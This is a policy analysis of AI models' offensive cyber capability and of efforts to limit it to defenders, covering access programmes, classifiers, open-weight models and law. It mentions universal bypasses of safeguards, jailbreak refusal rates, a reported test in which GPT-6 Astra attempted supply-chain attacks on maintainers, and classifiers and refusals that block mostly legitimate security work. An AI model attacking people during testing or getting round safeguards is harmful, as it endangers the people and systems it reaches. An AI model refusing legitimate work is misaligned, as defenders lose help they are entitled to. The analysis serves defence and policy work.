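The NCSC published its latest assessment on 1 December 2026, alongside the Zero Energy results. In the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Peter Haigh argues that the progress of the strongest models changes the risks for every organisation. He advises them to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

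In its annual review, published a month earlier, the NCSC expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient without changing what they want. The agency's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) calls the gains in speed and efficiency "highly likely". The agency also considers it highly likely that AI-powered malware will feature in a ransomware attack on critical UK infrastructure by 2028.

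Haigh's advice, as Infosecurity Magazine reports it, is mostly about removing easy ways in, and Haigh acknowledges that none of it is new. Haigh says organisations should take systems off the internet if they don't need to be there, know who owns the rest, and fix weaknesses within hours instead of days. They should also disconnect old systems that nobody can patch or monitor, protect administrators' accounts, and practise recovering from an attack.

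The advice fits the way most attacks begin. Among large organisations, 88% of incidents started through public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts or remote services, according to ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had*. Better bug-finding helps with some of these, but it can't stop an intruder who has a working password. Closing the easy routes helps a company against both human attackers and AI agents.

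Patching within hours is the hardest recommendation to follow because it leaves little time to check that the patch won't break anything. Chismon's framework for judging automated defence partly addresses this problem. Its criteria are how far an action reaches, how much harm it could do, how critical the affected system is, how predictable the outcome is, and whether staff can undo it. By those standards, an agent could reasonably disconnect one employee's laptop for an hour, but a person should approve a firewall change that affects the whole company.

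Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* also describes measures in the NCSC's November guidance that are aimed specifically at agents. Defenders can remove details from error messages that might help an agent plan its next step, and limit how many requests one account can make. They can also plant decoys, such as false login details that no legitimate user would use. When an agent tries one, defenders get an early and fairly unambiguous warning, which Chismon says their work usually lacks. The agent also wastes part of its budget on a useless account.

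## Can offensive capability be limited to defenders?

An agent that can find security flaws will find them for attackers as well as defenders. Developers and governments have therefore tried to control who uses such models, which requests the models accept and what they learn in training. Each control hinders some defenders, and most work only while the developer keeps the model on its own servers.

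### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a developer's rule that a model with certain skills must have stricter safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two such levels for cybersecurity. OpenAI counts a model as High if it can develop working zero-day exploits for remote attacks on well-defended systems, or meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical if it can do either of the following:

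- find flaws and build working zero-day exploits of every severity level, in many hardened and critical real-world systems, without human help
- plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal

OpenAI first treated a model as having High cyber capability in February 2026. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that it couldn't rule out Critical capability in GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September it designated Astra its first Critical model. It had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards.

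The definition leaves a lot to judgment. Its first condition refers to "many" systems, but OpenAI's main published evidence from real products is a set of exploits for one browser and one operating system. OpenAI may have had unpublished evidence, or it may have decided to be cautious. It also judges for itself whether its safeguards are good enough, and it concluded that Astra's were. Reaching the Critical level therefore delayed and restricted Astra's release but didn't prevent it.

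The main drawback of a threshold for defenders is a longer wait for a better tool. The wait is worthwhile if attackers have to wait too, but a threshold binds only the company that adopts it. It also concerns the most difficult attacks, while the criminals who used ARTEX got into real companies with cheap models far from the frontier.

### Choosing who gets access

Anthropic itself chose who could use Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026 it gave roughly 50 organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing. The core group was 12 American technology companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. In June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers.

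Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and estimates that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing such partners is a sensible way to ration a scarce tool, because one repair to a widely used program can protect everyone who installs it. The early partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity within about two months. But Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need such tools, and if the number is 200,000, the programme reached about one in a thousand of them.

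Some Europeans objected to being left out. CNA's *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say* reports that large American banks got the model before European ones, and that Joachim Nagel, head of Germany's central bank, called for all institutions to have it. Rzeczpospolita's *UE walczy o Mythosa. Amerykanie odcięli Europę od cybertarczy AI* quotes Stéphanie Yon-Courtin, a French member of the European Parliament, as arguing that Europe can't call itself autonomous if Washington decides which models it may use. The Polish article also reports that three Japanese banks were about to get access with the US Treasury Secretary's approval, and that Israel's cyber directorate was asking for it.

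OpenAI started from a different principle. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), it wrote that it didn't think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". In February it began verifying individual users' identities automatically, and in April it announced plans to admit thousands of people and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, an existing model that it had further trained to refuse fewer security tasks. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them.

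By the end of November, the rules of OpenAI's programme, now called Daybreak, looked more like Anthropic's. The programme has two levels of approval. Blue is for work such as checking reported flaws, analysing malware and testing patches, and Red is for advanced security assessments and research into new flaws. The table, based on OpenAI's help page, shows what each level offers a user whose organisation has no other approval.

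| Model | No approval | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

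Individuals can apply for Blue but not for Red. A volunteer who maintains an important library alone therefore gets no extra freedom with OpenAI's strongest models, while a large company may. In September, OpenAI said defenders would get Astra's advanced skills through Blue, after an initial group of testers. By November, Blue gave people extra freedom with Astra only if their organisation also had Red.

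Money is less of an obstacle for some small defenders. OpenAI has committed $1 billion to subsidise Daybreak, Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. The subsidy at first gives priority to American organisations such as utilities, community banks and open-source maintainers with few security resources.

Approved users also give up some privacy. Daybreak doesn't automatically include zero data retention, under which OpenAI keeps no copy of a customer's requests. Keeping copies helps OpenAI notice misuse, but it creates the privacy problem that Normann and colleagues wanted to solve with a small local model.

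Giving more organisations access helps more defenders but makes it more likely that someone will misuse it. Suppose one approved organisation in a thousand is dishonest or has lost control of its account. The chance of at least one such case is about 18% with 200 organisations and over 99% with 5,000. Stolen accounts are a realistic concern, since the agents that Amazon caught on its decoy systems were looking for keys to commercial AI models. OpenAI accepts requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from network addresses that the customer has registered, which makes a stolen key less useful.

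A government can also take access away. On 12 June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls such controls on AI models unprecedented. Anthropic responded by disabling Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer, not only foreign nationals, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The company presumably had no quick way to check each user's nationality.

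*Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some early users of Mythos Preview, including the American companies Dragos and Cisco, kept their access, while the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost it. A defender's nationality is a poor indicator of how many people it protects. DW reports that the department later lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed, among other conditions, to proactively look for and address security risks. By September, ENISA was testing Mythos 5, according to *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (The New Indian Express, 2026).

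### Refusals and classifiers

A request to test one's own system can be identical to a request to attack someone else's. Suppose a user asks a model to check whether a site's login page accepts an empty password. The site's owner is entitled to ask this, unlike an intruder, but the model usually can't verify who owns the site, and either person can claim to have permission. An identity check supplies some of the missing information, which is why OpenAI links its refusal settings to approved accounts. But a verified security engineer could still be testing someone else's system.

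OpenAI trains the model to refuse harmful requests and runs classifiers, separate programs that look for signs of abuse. Some classifiers examine activity inside the model as well as the text. Staff and automated systems also review use afterwards and act against abusive accounts. OpenAI gives users it considers high-risk a model that refuses more requests.

In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around these refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures don't predict how often a real attacker would succeed, because OpenAI chose the requests and the classifiers might stop some that the model accepts.

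AISI, an outside tester, also announced in February 2026 that it had found universal bypasses, which work for many different requests, in even the best-defended systems. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough to release Mythos-level skills to the public, but by 12 June it had released a less powerful version more widely. DW reported that the Commerce Department's order followed the discovery of weaknesses that could allow misuse.

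Stricter classifiers stop more attackers, but they also block more legitimate users, who far outnumber attackers. If 100 of every 100,000 security requests are malicious, a classifier that catches 95% of them and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest would block 95 malicious requests and 999 legitimate ones. More than nine in ten blocked requests would be legitimate. Even if the classifier wrongly blocked only 0.1% of legitimate requests, it would block about as many of them as malicious ones.

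OpenAI acknowledges that Astra's safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to security. Gooding reports that, at launch, the public version of Astra would review code and write patches but would refuse to create a proof-of-concept exploit, a harmless demonstration that a flaw is real. This refusal hinders attackers, but it also makes bug reports and patches harder to check.

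### Training for defence

Developers can also train a model on defensive tasks and leave out exploitation, so that it gets more practice at the work defenders need. A verifier could reward a working patch, or a detection rule that flags an attack and ignores ordinary traffic.

Defence and attack share many skills, though. To detect an attack, for example, an agent has to know what one looks like. *Minerva*, the project on threat-intelligence work, is a useful test because its training tasks are clearly defensive. Alam and colleagues trained models on 32,000 examples of 16 tasks, none of which required an exploit. The tasks included classifying software flaws, linking detection rules to the attack techniques they detect, and choosing countermeasures.

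On CanaryExploit, which tests skill at exploiting programs, the original Llama-3.1-8B scored 10.9%. Training it on the defensive tasks with plain GRPO reduced the score to zero, but the full Minerva method, which also teaches the model from explanations of correct answers, raised it above 10.9%. On WMDP-Cyber, a set of questions about potentially dangerous security knowledge, the model trained with the full method didn't score higher than the one trained with plain GRPO.

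The same defensive tasks led to opposite results on the exploit test, depending on the training method. The score of zero may mean only that the model stopped giving answers in a usable form, and the test covered just one model per training method. Alam and colleagues expect that a better understanding of flaws and attack techniques may improve exploit-related scores, and they treat any such gain as a sign that the training could help attackers as well as defenders. Their result is weak evidence that defensive training increases offensive skill, but it is a reason not to assume that such training is harmless.

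Leaving exploitation tasks out of training may still help, since the MiMo-V2.6 results suggest that practice at triggering bugs doesn't teach a model everything an attacker needs. But if Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview is right, a strong enough model can learn to write exploits from general training in programming and reasoning. Removing enough programming from the training to prevent that would also make the model much worse at repairing software.

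Another option is to remove dangerous material from a model's pretraining data. AISI studied this for open-weight protein models and found that it was effective and selective, but that further training might undo it. The method is probably harder to apply to software, because an explanation of how to prevent a flaw usually describes the flaw too.

### Open-weight models

Identity checks, classifiers and account bans work because users have to go through the developer. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without them. Refusal training remains in the downloaded weights, but AISI says that anyone with the weights can often reverse it easily. The developer also can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. Open release is therefore the hardest problem for any attempt to reserve these skills for defenders.

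How long closed models stay ahead therefore matters. In July 2026 AISI estimated that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models in cybersecurity, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The low end of the range comes from AISI's narrow tasks and the high end from its cyber ranges.

They are also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, using 100 million tokens on a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 on tasks that both models solved every time. The lower prices help defenders with small budgets as much as they help attackers.

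Later in July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The table shows the main results from their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: overall score | 24% | 32% | – |
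| ExploitBench: ran code of its choosing | – | 0 of 41 flaws | 20 of 41 on average |
| The Last Ones: average steps out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| The Last Ones: complete runs | – | 1 of 10 | 6 or 7 of 10 |

Kimi K3 completed one of its ten runs, showing that an open-weight model could take over a small, weakly defended network. Mythos Preview had become the first model of any kind to do so about three months earlier. One success in ten runs is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from almost zero to about 45%, so the average number of steps is more informative. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, close to the 16 that AISI reported for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out five months before Kimi K3.

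The results on exploits suggest a longer delay. Kimi K3 never ran its own code on ExploitBench, while Mythos Preview had done so for 18 flaws in the spring. The assessment was preliminary, and the agencies could run only some of their usual tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the attacks. Moonshot later published the weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Criminals are unlikely to obey a licence that forbids misuse.

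Help Net Security reports that Peter Haigh of the NCSC expects open models to match Astra's cyber skills in 2027, based on a lag of 4 to 6 months. Astra came out in early September 2026, so that lag would mean January to March. However, AISI measured the lag by comparing open models with closed ones from before Mythos Preview, and it warned that the result doesn't predict whether open developers can repeat the large jumps since then. Kimi K3's failure to complete a single exploit is a reason to expect a longer delay. On the other hand, MiMo-V2.6-Pro has since matched Mythos Preview's score on ExploitGym, by Xiaomi's own measurement. Some time in 2027 therefore seems likely, but the early months are far from certain.

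Restricted access gives chosen defenders a head start of roughly this length to find and repair flaws before attackers have a similar model without safeguards. Because of the patching gap, makers have to publish repairs early enough for users to install them before the head start ends. A six-month lead can help protect a browser that updates itself within days, but it does very little for a hospital device that nobody can patch.

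Open weights also protect defenders from decisions made elsewhere. A European security team using a downloaded model would not have lost access to it under the American order in June. The team can also adapt the model to its own systems. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models while fighting off OpenAI's agents.

### Publishing environments, code and weights

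The same argument applies to research. Releases like those from Xiaomi and the PrivEsc-LLM project let other researchers check the results and find mistakes. The Avalon-M1 team, for example, found mistakes in Xiaomi's programming environment.

Attackers save money too. At the prices most of Barber and Denain's interviewees gave, 1,000 custom-made tasks would cost between $200,000 and $2 million. An attacker who downloads a published set of tasks pays only for computing, and one who downloads a trained model doesn't have to pay for training.

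A release should be judged by how much it adds to what attackers already have. PrivEsc-LLM adds fairly little apart from its small size, because attackers can already download its more reliable teacher model. By contrast, if open models still can't reliably build complete browser exploits, publishing good training environments for that task could give attackers an ability they would otherwise have to wait for. A rule that treated both releases the same way would be too strict for the first or too loose for the second.

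Researchers can also choose an option between full release and secrecy, such as publishing the method and results, letting vetted groups use the environments, and releasing the rest later. Alam and colleagues plan a staged release of Minerva's models if a safety review finds a higher risk of misuse. A delay is most useful when open models are about to acquire the skill anyway, because the material then adds less by the time it comes out. Withholding code may become less effective as agents improve, since they may be able to rebuild it from limited information. In October 2026 AISI reported on whether coding agents could do this with biological AI tools, and the same question applies to security research.

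### What the law requires

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers who sign the chapter must assess several kinds of risk, including that a model could help with cyberattacks. They must also decide what level of risk is acceptable, apply safeguards, protect model weights from theft and report serious incidents. The code doesn't require them to limit offensive capabilities to defenders.

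The Act may not apply before a model goes on the market. The law firm CMS, in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, points to an exemption for research, testing and development before that point. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but CMS thinks Project Glasswing probably didn't count as such testing. CMS also thinks the Act would cover a model used to hack systems in the EU, even if its developer blocked European users.

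California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, including risks from using their models internally. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, if they could cause mass casualties or at least $1 billion in damage. Attacks that people direct closely may fall outside this part of the definition, even if AI does most of the hacking. New York's RAISE Act (2025) has similar aims. Both laws mainly require planning and disclosure, and let developers decide who may use a model.

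In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which about 40 countries coordinate their export controls, expanded its control list to include products specially designed to create, control or deliver "intrusion software", and technology for developing such software. It later added exceptions for reporting flaws and responding to attacks. A general-purpose model probably doesn't count as specially designed for intrusion, though a model trained only to write exploits might. This question didn't arise with the June order to Anthropic, which named the company's models directly.

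None of these rules was written for training environments. A typical CTF environment contains a vulnerable program and a verifier, neither of which is designed to break into anything. A complete exploit included as a reference solution would come closer to what the export rules cover, but US controls generally don't apply to material that anyone can download.

The AI laws affect training mainly through the amount of computing used. California's limit counts reinforcement learning, but doesn't distinguish training on hacking from training on poetry. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per active parameter for each token. MiMo-V2.6-Pro, with 42 billion active parameters, would reach the EU's limit after about 40 trillion tokens and California's after about 400 trillion. A specialist model with 4 billion parameters would need more than ten times as many tokens to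 reach either limit, however good it became at hacking.
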